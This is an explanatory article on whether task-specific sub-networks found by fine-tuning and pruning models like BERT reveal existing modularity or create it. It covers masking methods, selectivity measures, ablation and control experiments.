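# Do Task-Specific Sub-networks Found by Fine-Tuning and Pruning Reveal Modularity in a Pretrained Model or Create It?

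## What is a task-specific sub-network, and how is one extracted?

A task-specific sub-network is a part of a neural network that can perform one task without the rest of it. Researchers extract sub-networks to learn how a network's abilities are organised. If the part that detects paraphrases and the part that judges the sentiment of a review overlap little, the network looks modular, meaning that different functions depend on different parts of it. A common way to extract a sub-network is to train the whole network further on the task (fine-tuning) and then remove parts of it (pruning). The sub-network may have existed before fine-tuning, or fine-tuning and pruning may have created it.

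### Weights, training and pruning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Each step uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

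Much of the research on this question concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads, each with its own weights, and each head takes a weighted average over the positions in the text. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) expresses the block's output as the sum of its heads' outputs. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each position separately through a wide row of neurons. Many of these experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 110 million weights in total.

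Pretraining gives the network its general-purpose weights, written θ0. BERT, for example, was pretrained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one task, t, and produces new weights, θt. With BERT, researchers also attach a small output layer for each task, which held less than 3% of the network's parameters in the experiments in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020). Ordinary fine-tuning is dense, meaning it can change every weight in the model. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore treats the base model and the fine-tuned specialist as two models and looks for the components that account for the difference between them.

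Pruning removes parts of a network, in practice by setting weights to zero. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, from structured pruning, which removes whole units such as attention heads, feed-forward neurons or entire layers. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, removes a head by masking the block of the output matrix that carries the head's result onward, and removes a neuron by masking its row in the matrix that follows. Unstructured pruning gives the finest control, but structured pruning leaves smaller, regular matrices that ordinary chips handle well.

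In some large language models, pruning can remove a larger unit, called an expert. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes these mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has several feed-forward networks, the experts, instead of one. Only a few experts run for any given token (a word or piece of a word), but the computer must store them all, which is the usual reason for pruning some. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) use data from a task domain to choose the experts that together best reproduce the layer's original output. They then adjust the weights of the experts they keep, so the pruned model no longer consists only of parts that the pretrained model had.

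### Two procedures

A mask m is a list with an entry for each removable part of the model, 1 if the part stays and 0 if it is removed. Applying the mask means multiplying the weights θ by m entry by entry, written θ⊙m. If three weights are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, the result is 0.8, 0 and 0.5. In masks over heads or experts, all the weights in the same head or expert share one mask value.

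Fine-tune-then-prune works as follows for a task t:

1. Start from the pretrained weights θ0.
2. Train on task t until the weights reach θt.
3. Search for a mask mt that removes as much of θt as possible while performance on t stays above a chosen level.
4. Keep θt⊙mt.

For another task u, the researcher goes back to θ0 and repeats all four steps, which gives θu⊙mu. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) did this for the nine language tasks of the GLUE benchmark, with five random seeds per task, in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*.

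Frozen-weight masking skips step 2. The search for a mask runs directly on the existing weights, so the masks for both tasks apply to the same weights, giving θ0⊙mt and θ0⊙mu. The network may well have been trained on the tasks already. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, froze a network that had been trained jointly to steer towards several marine species, then looked for a mask for each species. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks to spot the odd one out among four images, using a rule that combined two conditions (one shape lies inside the other, and the shapes touch). They then froze each network and looked for one mask per condition.

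With fine-tune-then-prune, the sub-network θt⊙mt is part of the fine-tuned model θt, and θu⊙mu is part of θu. Neither is part of the pretrained model θ0. The two sub-networks can look perfectly separate even though no single model contains both.

Researchers can also apply a mask from a fine-tuned model to the original weights, a step known as mask transfer. Chen and colleagues did this with BERT, but they trained the sub-network on the task before scoring it. They call a sub-network "matching" if, after training, it does at least as well as the full network trained in the same way. A matching sub-network has a good starting point for learning the task, but the test does not measure whether it could do the task before training.

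The difference between the procedures matters because people make practical decisions based on where an ability is located. Asiaee points out that anyone deciding where to edit, monitor or retrain a specialist needs a causal map of where its extra behaviour comes from. Someone who deploys θt needs a map of θt, but a developer who wants to remove an ability from the general model, or an auditor who wants to watch for it there, needs a map of the general model, and θt may be a poor guide to that. Locating an ability is hard even when the weights are unchanged. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) learned masks on instruction-following models without changing their weights, and concluded that editing or erasing a fact as it appears in one question format may leave it intact in others.

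### Choosing a mask by importance

BERT's 144 heads allow 2^144 different masks, which is too many to try. One alternative is to score every part and remove the parts with the lowest scores. The usual score for a single weight is its absolute value, on the assumption that small weights matter least. Heads need a different score, and most studies use the one that Michel and colleagues introduced.

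They multiply the output of each head h by a mask variable ξh, so that the attention block computes the sum of ξh · Att_h(x) over all its heads, where Att_h(x) is the output of head h on input x. In the intact network every ξh equals 1, and setting one to 0 removes that head. The importance of a head is then the expected absolute gradient of the loss L with respect to its mask variable:

I_h = E_x | ∂L(x) / ∂ξh |

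The average is over examples x from the task. Without the absolute value, a head that lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others could score near zero, because the two effects would cancel. By the chain rule, the quantity inside the bars equals the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A head therefore scores low if its output is small or if changing that output barely affects the loss. One forward and one backward pass per example are enough to score every head. Michel and colleagues then rescale the scores within each layer.

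Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, used this score in a typical extraction loop, but for languages instead of tasks. They start with a model fine-tuned for a task in one language, score its heads on data in that language, and remove the 10% with the lowest scores. They repeat this until performance falls to 95% of its original value. The remaining heads are the language's sub-network. Prasanna and colleagues used a limit of 90% and scored whole feed-forward blocks in the same way. The limit is a convention, and a higher one leaves a larger sub-network.

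The score is also an approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to ξh, whereas pruning changes it from 1 to 0. A head's importance depends on which other parts of the network have been removed. About 22% of heads survived when Prasanna and colleagues pruned heads alone, but 49% survived when they also pruned feed-forward blocks, presumably because the network then had to rely more on its heads.

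The formula doesn't require a separate fine-tuning run for each task. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) computes the same score for each task in a single multi-task model, then prunes the most important heads for a task instead of the least important, to see what gets worse. How to pick the mask and whether to change the weights first are separate decisions, though studies often make them together.

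### Learning a mask

The alternative is to find the mask by training, with the weights frozen and only the mask free to change. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed the version that many later studies follow, and Liu and colleagues give it in a particularly plain form. Each weight i gets one trainable number l_i, its logit. A sigmoid function squeezes the logit into a value between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that value into a decision:

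p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−l_i)), and m_i = 1 if p_i > 0.5, otherwise 0

A weight with a logit of 2 has p = 0.88 and is kept, while one with a logit of −1 has p = 0.27 and is removed. Csordás and colleagues start every weight with a 0.9 probability of being kept. They require each mask value to be exactly zero or one because a fractional mask could rescale the weights, and the search might then change the function the network computes instead of finding a part of it.

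Training minimises the sum of a task loss and a sparsity penalty. Liu and colleagues use a penalty of λ times the sum of all the p_i, where λ is set by the researcher. The penalty pushes every logit down, and a weight survives only if the task loss pushes its logit up strongly enough to counter this. A larger λ therefore gives a smaller sub-network.

The threshold makes the logits hard to train because a tiny change in a logit almost never flips a decision from keep to remove. The slope of the threshold function is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the gradient carries no information. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, uses the hard zero or one to compute the network's output but computes the gradient as if the smooth sigmoid value had been used. The resulting gradient is not strictly correct, but it indicates which way to adjust each logit. Csordás and colleagues also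 add random noise and sample several masks per batch of examples to improve the estimate.

The task loss can reward either correct answers or agreement with the original network. Liu and colleagues train their masks to reproduce the full network's outputs. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, does the same for an image classifier and explains that a mask trained on the correct labels is rewarded for fixing the model's mistakes, so it can end up following rules that the model does not use.

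### Modularity in the wiring and in the function

"Modular" can describe a network's structure or its function. A network is structurally modular if its connections form clusters, with more or stronger links within clusters than between them. It is functionally modular if different functions depend on different parts, so that removing one part leaves the functions of the others intact. Sub-network studies are about functional modularity, which can't be reliably inferred from how the network is connected.

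Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two groups of 100 neurons, showed each group a different handwritten digit, and varied the number of connections between the groups. Their measure of structural modularity, Q, runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when no connections join the groups. At Q = 0.35, the groups showed little or no specialization in their own digits. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49. Zhang found a similar gap between structure and function in a much larger network. Pruning 70% of a vision transformer's weights and then retraining it doubled a measure of clustering in the weights, from 0.27 to 0.54, but the sets of units behind the model's decisions about each image class became no smaller and no more separate.

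A jointly trained network can contain task-selective parts without fine-tuning for each task, but how distinct they are depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks jointly on five rules of binary arithmetic, with a penalty that favours few connections. They disabled each weight in turn, recorded how much each rule's output changed, and kept roughly the quarter of weights with the largest effect on each rule. These sub-networks preserved much of the accuracy on their own rule and lost accuracy on the others. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score for how strongly a weight's importance was concentrated on a single rule was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first hidden layer stayed largely shared throughout.

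Csordás and colleagues also distinguish specialization from reuse. A network specializes if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses a module if it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function. Typical networks in their experiments specialized but did not reuse modules. For example, computing a·b and computing (c+d)·e both involve a multiplication. A network that reuses modules would have one multiplier for both, but a network could also learn a separate multiplier for each. The masks for the two multiplications would then barely overlap even though the function is identical, so separate sub-networks are not always evidence of separate functions.

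### Sufficiency, necessity and overlap

Given a mask m, we can test whether the sub-network is sufficient and whether it is necessary for a task. It is sufficient if θ⊙m still scores well on the task by itself, and necessary if ablating it, which leaves θ⊙(1−m), destroys performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applies the same criteria to circuits, which in interpretability research are small sets of connected components that are causally responsible for a behaviour.

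Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. If a network holds two copies of a mechanism, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. An early layer that every task depends on is necessary for all of them but not sufficient for any. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore tested their circuits for both properties in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They fixed each removed unit at its average activation instead of setting it to zero. This disturbs the rest of the network differently, so the two kinds of ablation may give different results.

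The terms also vary between studies. Elhelo and colleagues test sufficiency by blanking out the subject of a question and then restoring only the selected components' activations from the intact question. If the model then gives the right answer, the components carry enough information, but this doesn't show that they can do the task alone, because the rest of the model is still running. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a circuit "faithful" if it still performs when everything else in a chosen set of components is removed.

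Removing any large piece of a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani also remove a random set of components with the same size and mix as the circuit. They count only the extra damage from removing the circuit as necessity. The circuit might still matter equally for every task. Selectivity is the damage that ablating task A's sub-network does to task A, minus the damage it does to task B. If accuracy falls by 40 points on A and by 5 on B, selectivity is 35 points. Measuring it requires a model that can already do both tasks. A model fine-tuned on A alone may not qualify, since it may have no output layer for B.

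Overlap is the extent to which two masks keep the same parts. It is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. If one mask keeps 40 of BERT's 144 heads, another keeps 60, and they share 30, the union is 70 heads and the IoU is 0.43. Csordás and colleagues also divide the number of shared parts by the number in the smaller sub-network. In this example the result is 0.75, which means that three quarters of the smaller sub-network lies inside the larger one.

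An IoU means little without a baseline, because large masks overlap by chance. Two random masks of 40 and 60 heads would share about 17 and have an IoU of 0.2. The size of the units also matters, because two tasks can rely on the same block while using different neurons inside it. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks but hundreds of thousands of neurons. With fine-tune-then-prune, IoU can also overstate how much two sub-networks share, because a mask records the positions of weights but not their values. If mt and mu both keep weight number 500, they count as sharing it, even though fine-tuning may have given that weight quite different values in θt and θu.

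## What could explain a clean sub-network, and which controls tell the explanations apart?

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes and prunes a pretrained model for two tasks, A and B. The two sub-networks share almost no parts, and each performs its own task but fails on the other. At least five explanations fit this result, and only some imply that the pretrained model was modular.

### Five explanations

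The pretrained model may already have had separate parts. If two functions have little in common, pretraining can improve one through weights that barely affect the other. Fine-tuning would then make small adjustments, and pruning would remove the rest of the network. Csordás and colleagues argue that a mask on a trained network scores best when it selects the sub-network that already performs the function well, so there is little to gain from assembling a new one.

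Fine-tuning may have strengthened a weak separation. Perhaps the pretrained model used some heads slightly more for A than for B. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so training on A would mostly change the parts that already mattered for A, and a small initial difference could grow.

Fine-tuning may also have created a separation that the pretrained model didn't have. The two fine-tuning runs are separate, so a function that both tasks shared in the pretrained model can end up in different places in θA and θB.

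A fourth possibility is that the mask search created the separation. A mask over BERT's individual weights involves about 110 million yes-or-no choices, which may be enough to assemble a working function from parts that never worked together before. In a review of earlier work, Asiaee notes that strong task-specific sub-networks exist even in untrained weights.

The sparsity penalty may instead have forced a shared computation into fewer parts. Networks often contain several near-copies of the same feature. Without a penalty, the masks for A and B could both keep all the copies, so they would overlap. The penalty pushes each mask to keep only as many copies as its task requires, and the two masks may keep different ones.

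Most of these explanations can be true at once. The only two that contradict each other are that the pretrained model already had fully separate parts for A and B, and that fine-tuning built the same separation from nothing. Even those two could each be right about different layers or pairs of tasks. The search and the penalty usually act together, and they can exaggerate a separation that is real, so a study has to estimate how much each one contributed.

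### A network with two units

A tiny network shows how a clean result can come from a fully shared computation. It has one input, x, with E[x²] = 1, and two hidden units, h1 and h2, which both equal x. Tasks A and B have separate outputs, each equal to ½h1 + ½h2. The right answer to both tasks is x, so the network makes no errors. The two tasks use the same units in the same way.

Now keep only h1 for task A. The output falls to ½x, and the mean squared error becomes

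E[(x − ½x)²] = ¼ E[x²] = 0.25

That is the best a single unit can do with frozen weights. If fine-tuning can adjust h1's outgoing weight, it raises that weight from ½ to 1. Then h1 alone produces the output x, which previously took both units, and the error is 0.

Suppose a sparsity penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit kept. With frozen weights, the total is 2λ for keeping both units, 0.25 + λ for keeping one, and 1 for keeping neither, so the one-unit mask has the lowest total only if λ is between 0.25 and 0.75. If the remaining weight can adapt, the total for keeping one unit falls to λ, which is the lowest for any λ between 0 and 1. Retraining therefore produces a one-unit sub-network even under penalties below 0.25, which are too weak to produce it with frozen weights.

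Nothing in the loss favours h1 over h2, so the choice of which unit to keep is random and would vary between runs. Half the time, the masks for A and B will keep different units, so their overlap will be 0 and the two sub-networks will look perfectly modular. Yet removing h1 from the original network raises the error on both tasks from 0 to 0.25.

Compare a network in which A's output is simply h1 and B's output is simply h2. The masks can be exactly the same as before, but ablation gives a different result:

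| | Both tasks use both units | A uses h1, B uses h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | A keeps h1, B keeps h2 (by chance) | A keeps h1, B keeps h2 |
| Overlap (IoU) | 0 | 0 |
| Errors on A and B without h1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 |
| Errors on A and B without h2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 1 |

In a larger network, random choices between copies would rarely give an overlap of zero. If two masks each keep one unit at random from each of 100 duplicated pairs, they share about 50 of the roughly 150 units kept by either, an IoU of 0.33. An overlap close to zero across many units therefore needs another cause, which could still be fine-tuning.

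### Selectivity, in both directions

The ablation results in this example can be expressed as a selectivity score. Write P_t(θ) for the performance of weights θ on task t. The damage to task t from removing A's sub-network is

D_t(m_A) = P_t(θ) − P_t(θ⊙(1 − m_A))

and the selectivity of the two sub-networks is

S_A = D_A(m_A) − D_B(m_A)

S_B = D_B(m_B) − D_A(m_B)

For a claim about the pretrained model, θ has to be θ0. If we measure damage by the rise in error, both scores are 0 in the shared network and 1 in the separate one.

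A positive S_A may only mean that A is the more fragile task. Suppose that removing almost any large piece of the model lowers A's score by 40 points and B's by 10. A's sub-network then has a selectivity of 30, as would almost any other large piece. Removing B's sub-network exposes the problem, because it also harms A more than B and S_B is −30. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, take this test of both sub-networks from neuroscience, where it is called double dissociation. Damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse.

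Removing the second task's sub-network as well as the first's can change the conclusion. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to do both addition and multiplication, then learned a mask for each with the weights frozen. Removing the weights in the addition mask left accuracy at 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication, a selectivity of 56 points. Removing the weights in the multiplication mask left 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication, a selectivity of 3 points. Addition therefore depended on the weights used for multiplication much more than multiplication depended on those used for addition. The first result alone would have suggested a much cleaner split between the tasks.

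Ablation in both directions is stronger evidence than low overlap because it tests what the model can still do without each set of parts, rather than only comparing the two sets. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to six language models and 46 tasks. It disables the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for one task and scores the model on another. Disabling the neurons for language tasks introduced grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning. Disabling those for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

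Ablation can still miss a real separation if it removes the wrong kind of part. Suppose task A depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and task B on their difference. Removing either neuron harms both tasks, but removing the sum while preserving the difference harms only A. Saha and colleagues found this pattern in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, the index of double dissociation for two tasks with no computation in common was 0.00 when they removed individual units and 0.47 when they removed combinations of units fitted to the tasks. Low selectivity in individual heads or neurons therefore doesn't rule out separation at another level.

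Redundancy can also hide the damage from removing weights. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. When they removed the hidden-layer weights that one sum relied on but left the first and last layers intact, accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums. When they also pruned the first and last layers, using a mask for the full task, accuracy on the affected sum fell to between 7% and 42%, depending on the network. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers held several sub-networks, each able to solve the problem.

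### Why a sub-network may fail on the other task

The failure of A's sub-network on B looks like evidence of specialization, but there are two other common causes.

One explanation is forgetting. Fine-tuning on A can overwrite weights that B needs, so the model may have lost B before pruning began. Forgetting also distorts selectivity if the researcher measures it in θA. Suppose B is a yes-or-no task on which the pretrained model scores 90% and θA scores 52%. Guessing gives 50%, so removing A's sub-network from θA can lower accuracy on B by only about 2 points. If it lowers accuracy on A by 40 points, the selectivity is 38, even if the same parts were essential to B in the pretrained model. Scoring θA on B before pruning would reveal the problem, and measuring selectivity in θ0 avoids it.

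The other cause is the objective of the mask search, which rewards a mask for A only for performance on A. The search removes any part that only B needs, because keeping it adds to the penalty without improving performance on A. This happens even with frozen weights, and even if the two tasks share nearly all of their computation.

In a network trained to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers received the same signals for both. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers, but still not at all in the first and last layers. A sub-network for a + b would therefore fail on c + d because it lacks the connections that carry c and d, although nearly the same hidden weights perform both additions. To find out whether B depends on A's parts, a researcher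 has to remove those parts from the full model and test B on what is left.

### Controls that use the pretrained weights

If frozen-weight masks on θ0 are separate and removing each one mainly harms its own task, fine-tuning wasn't needed to create the separation. If fine-tuning created it, the masks on θ0 should overlap heavily, or removing either one should harm both tasks by a similar amount. If the separation in θ0 is weak, the result should fall in between.

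The search and the penalty still affect which masks are found, so separate masks alone are weak evidence of modularity. Csordás and colleagues tested whether their masks had changed the computation by masking only the early layers or only the late layers. If the masked layers had started to compute something new, the unmasked layers should no longer have worked with them. Performance fell only slightly, except in a very large network with its early layers masked. A smaller version didn't have this problem, and they suspect that the large network combined several alternative pathways that the mask had cut in half.

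They also describe how to set the penalty. If it is too weak, both masks keep unnecessary weights and the tasks appear to share more than they do, but a penalty that is too strong removes weights that a task needs. To find a suitable value, they train a mask on the full set of tasks, raise the penalty until performance begins to drop, then lower it until the sub-network keeps, for instance, more than 95% of the original performance. In the two-unit example, a strict threshold like this would keep both units for both tasks, correctly showing that the tasks share both units.

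Frozen-weight masking can also miss an ability that the model has. A pretrained model often has no output layer for the task, so the researcher must train one, and that new layer may fail to use the ability.

Mask transfer followed by ablation tests the masks from the fine-tuned models on the pretrained model. The researcher removes the parts in mA and mB separately from θ0 and measures performance on both tasks. If the pretrained model had separate parts and fine-tuning left them in place, each removal should mainly harm its own task. If fine-tuning built the separation, those positions had no special role in θ0, and selectivity should be near zero. Selectivity should also be near zero if the search or the penalty picked arbitrary parts of a shared computation.

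But a failed transfer is still compatible with inherent modularity, because fine-tuning may have moved the function. In the earlier network, where A uses h1 and B uses h2, both units equal x, so any weights on h1 and h2 that add up to 1 solve task A perfectly. Random noise during fine-tuning could shift A's weight from h1 to h2 without raising the error much. The mask for A would then keep h2. Removing h2 from the original network ruins B and leaves A untouched, which gives a selectivity of −1 even though the network is perfectly modular. A frozen-weight mask on θ0 would have kept h1. If transfer fails and frozen-weight masking succeeds, the function probably moved during fine-tuning.

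### Baselines with nothing to find

One control applies the same procedure to an untrained model. Its weights are random and it has no learned functions, so any sub-network found in it is a product of the procedure. If the weights stay frozen, only the search and the penalty can create a sub-network. If the researcher trains the model on each task before pruning, training can also create one. If the results look as clean as those from the pretrained model, the clean result doesn't depend on pretraining.

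Lepori and colleagues ran the frozen version and found sub-networks that performed a single function, although ablating them did not produce the pattern expected of a modular network. This result shows that a mask search can produce a single-function sub-network even when there is none to find. It doesn't prove that the search did the same in a trained network, where a suitable sub-network may already exist.

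The comparison between trained and untrained networks is fair only if both get the same treatment. For each function, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting mask values and layers to mask in their trained networks. Among the combinations that gave at least 90% accuracy, they chose the one with the most selective ablation effect on validation data. They then used the same settings on the untrained networks. This favors the trained networks, because the settings were chosen for how modular they made those networks look. Lepori and colleagues did retrain the masks and score them on separate test data, which guards against masks that scored well by chance but doesn't remove this advantage.

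Shuffling a mask keeps the sub-network's size but randomises its contents, which shows how much overlap or damage to expect from size alone. The shuffling should take place within each layer, because layers differ in how much they matter and in how many parts a mask keeps there. Suppose a model has two layers of 12 heads, and the masks for two tasks each keep all 12 heads in the first layer and 2 in the second. Shuffling within layers gives an IoU of about 0.79, but shuffling across the whole network gives about 0.41. An observed IoU of 0.79 would look like strong sharing against the whole-network baseline, but it would not be evidence that the tasks prefer the same heads within a layer.

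If the pretrained model had separate parts, applying a real mask to θ0 should do more selective damage than applying shuffled versions of it. If the real mask only performs its task better than a shuffled one, the search could still be the cause, because any optimised mask should beat a random one. The shuffled mask must also stay untrained, because Choenni and colleagues found that random sub-networks can learn to specialize when fine-tuning is restricted to them.

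Matching a random mask to the learned mask's size may not be enough either, because the learned mask might contain larger or more active weights, and removing those would do more harm whatever their function. Zhang therefore used a stricter baseline. After pruning an image classifier without retraining it, Zhang restored some of the weights that pruning had removed from the circuit for one image class. This undid 94% of the damage summed over all the classes tested. Restoring the same number of weights from outside the circuit, matched for layer and pruning score, undid only 8%.

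### Meaningless tasks

Control tasks come from research on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. A probe that labels nouns and verbs correctly may have found the labels in the activations, or it may have learned to label words itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random label out of 45, the same wherever the word appeared, to tell these two cases apart. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words.

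A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could learn even random labels well, so its success on the real labels reveals less about the model. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores "selectivity", which is different from the difference in ablation damage defined above.

The equivalent for sub-networks is to invent two meaningless tasks and run the whole procedure on both. Each distinct word might get one random label for the first task and another for the second. No pretrained model should have a separate part for either task. If fine-tuning and pruning still produce two small sub-networks with little overlap, the procedure can create a separation by itself. Repeating the test with frozen weights shows whether the mask search can do this without fine-tuning.

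Control tasks can also guide the choice of what to prune. Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer of their more flexible probe to 10 units, which raised the gap between its accuracy on real and control labels from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, a popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably widen the gap. For masks, the equivalent of shrinking the hidden layer would be to prune whole heads instead of single weights, since a mask over 144 heads can memorise far less than one over millions of weights.

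However, a random task may be a poor match for a real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in a control task. The best way to do the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for new words, which is unlike understanding a sentence. Real and control tasks could therefore give different sub-networks just because they differ in kind or difficulty.

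The pretrained model may also help with the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption, behind control tasks, that a model's representations can't contain anything relevant to random labels. A model that identifies words well may be useful for a task based on word identity. Similarly, a sub-network for a control task might include a real part of the pretrained model that recognises words.

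A better control tests for the shortcut that could explain the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. For two language tasks, the shortcut might be a difference in vocabulary or sentence length, which the control tasks should preserve.

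### Successive steps of fine-tuning

Researchers can save the model at several points during fine-tuning and measure selectivity at each one. If the parts were already separate, selectivity should be high from the start. It should rise from above zero if fine-tuning strengthened a weak separation, and from near zero if fine-tuning created the separation. If the separation exists only in the masks, selectivity should stay low throughout.

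Some of the rise in selectivity may not reflect separation. A model that can't yet do A has no accuracy on A to lose, so selectivity will tend to rise as the model learns the task. If the model also forgets B, it has less accuracy on B to lose, and selectivity will rise further. Studies should therefore report performance on both tasks alongside selectivity, and train the output layers before the first measurement.

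The first measurement also has to come early enough to catch specialization as it develops. Shi and colleagues tracked their five-rule networks during training. With a fairly strong sparsity penalty, the concentration score for the deepest hidden layer rose from 0.52 at epoch 1,000 to its final 0.88 at epoch 5,000. With a penalty twice as strong, it was already 0.73 at epoch 1,000 and ended at 0.87, so much of the specialization had appeared before the first checkpoint. A rise in this score doesn't by itself establish that ablation would be selective.

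A model that has been fine-tuned but not pruned is a particularly useful checkpoint. Zhang measured how well the most important neurons for each image class distinguished that class from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 after fine-tuning alone, and 0.791 after pruning 70% of the weights and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning caused the decline, and pruning offset a little of it. Without the score for fine-tuning alone, pruning would seem to have made the neurons less specific to their classes.

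### Networks with a known answer

Finally, researchers can test the procedure on a network or task whose structure they know. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks on logical functions built from known sub-functions. In one function, the first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. The researchers measured how strongly each input was connected to each output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path between them and adding up the products.

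Ordinary training did not reveal the structure in networks with two or three hidden layers, since connections between unrelated inputs and outputs were not significantly weaker than those between related ones. Patil and colleagues then removed the least important units and individual weights in small steps, retraining after each step, until the network could no longer match its original accuracy. The division between the two halves then became visible. In a harder test, networks had to recognise two handwritten digits side by side, and the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials.

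The result shows that pruning with retraining can recover the structure of a *task*, but not that the network had this structure before pruning. The unpruned networks solved the logical functions perfectly, but their wiring did not reflect the division between the functions, so pruning and retraining may have built that structure. However, the measure of connection strength ignores the signs of the weights. Paths between unrelated inputs and outputs could cancel each other out, so the unpruned network might already have kept the two functions apart without the measure detecting it.

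The recovered structure also depended on the network and the pruning method. For a function with several levels, networks with too few layers merged the intermediate and final sub-functions into one module. When all the outputs relied on the same three intermediate units, Patil and colleagues could not isolate those units by pruning weights alone and had to prune whole units first. A clean module may therefore reflect how a network of that depth can solve the task.

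To test whether fine-tuning and pruning create modularity, we need pretrained networks whose structure we already know. Csordás and colleagues built one with copied weights, so they knew that its two sums shared the hidden layers, and their frozen-weight masks correctly showed the sharing. A fine-tune-then-prune procedure should be tested on the same kind of network and on one designed to have separate parts. If it finds separation in both, we can't use its results to determine which kind of network we started with. A procedure that passes this test in small networks may still fail in a large language model, where functions may overlap in more complicated ways.

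### What each explanation predicts

Frozen-weight masking with ablation in both directions is the most informative of these tests because it examines the pretrained model directly and can reveal when masks that look separate are not functionally separate. It can't show what fine-tuning did. That requires mask transfer or successive checkpoints. The table gives the results to expect if only one explanation applies, but real results may fall between the columns.

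| Control | Parts were already separate | Fine-tuning strengthened the separation | Fine-tuning built it | The mask search built it | The penalty forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-weight masks, then ablation in θ0 | Separate masks, selective damage | Partly separate masks, weakly selective damage | Overlapping masks or unselective damage | Separate masks, unselective damage | Separate masks only under a strong penalty, unselective damage |
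| Mask transfer, then ablation in θ0 | Selective damage, unless the function moved | Weakly selective damage, unless the function moved | Unselective damage | Unselective damage | Unselective damage |
| Untrained model | Much less clean than the pretrained model | Less clean than the pretrained model | Clean after training, but not with frozen weights | Clean even with frozen weights | Cleaner as the penalty grows |
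| Shuffled masks, matched by layer | Real masks do more selective damage in θ0 | Real masks do slightly more selective damage in θ0 | No difference in selective damage in θ0 | Real masks perform the task better, but their damage in θ0 is no more selective | Real masks overlap about as much as shuffled ones |
| Control tasks | Clean only for real tasks | Cleaner for real tasks | Clean for both after fine-tuning | Clean for both even with frozen weights | Clean for both under a strong penalty |
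| Selectivity at successive steps | High from the start | Above zero, then rising | Near zero, then rising | Near zero throughout | Near zero throughout |
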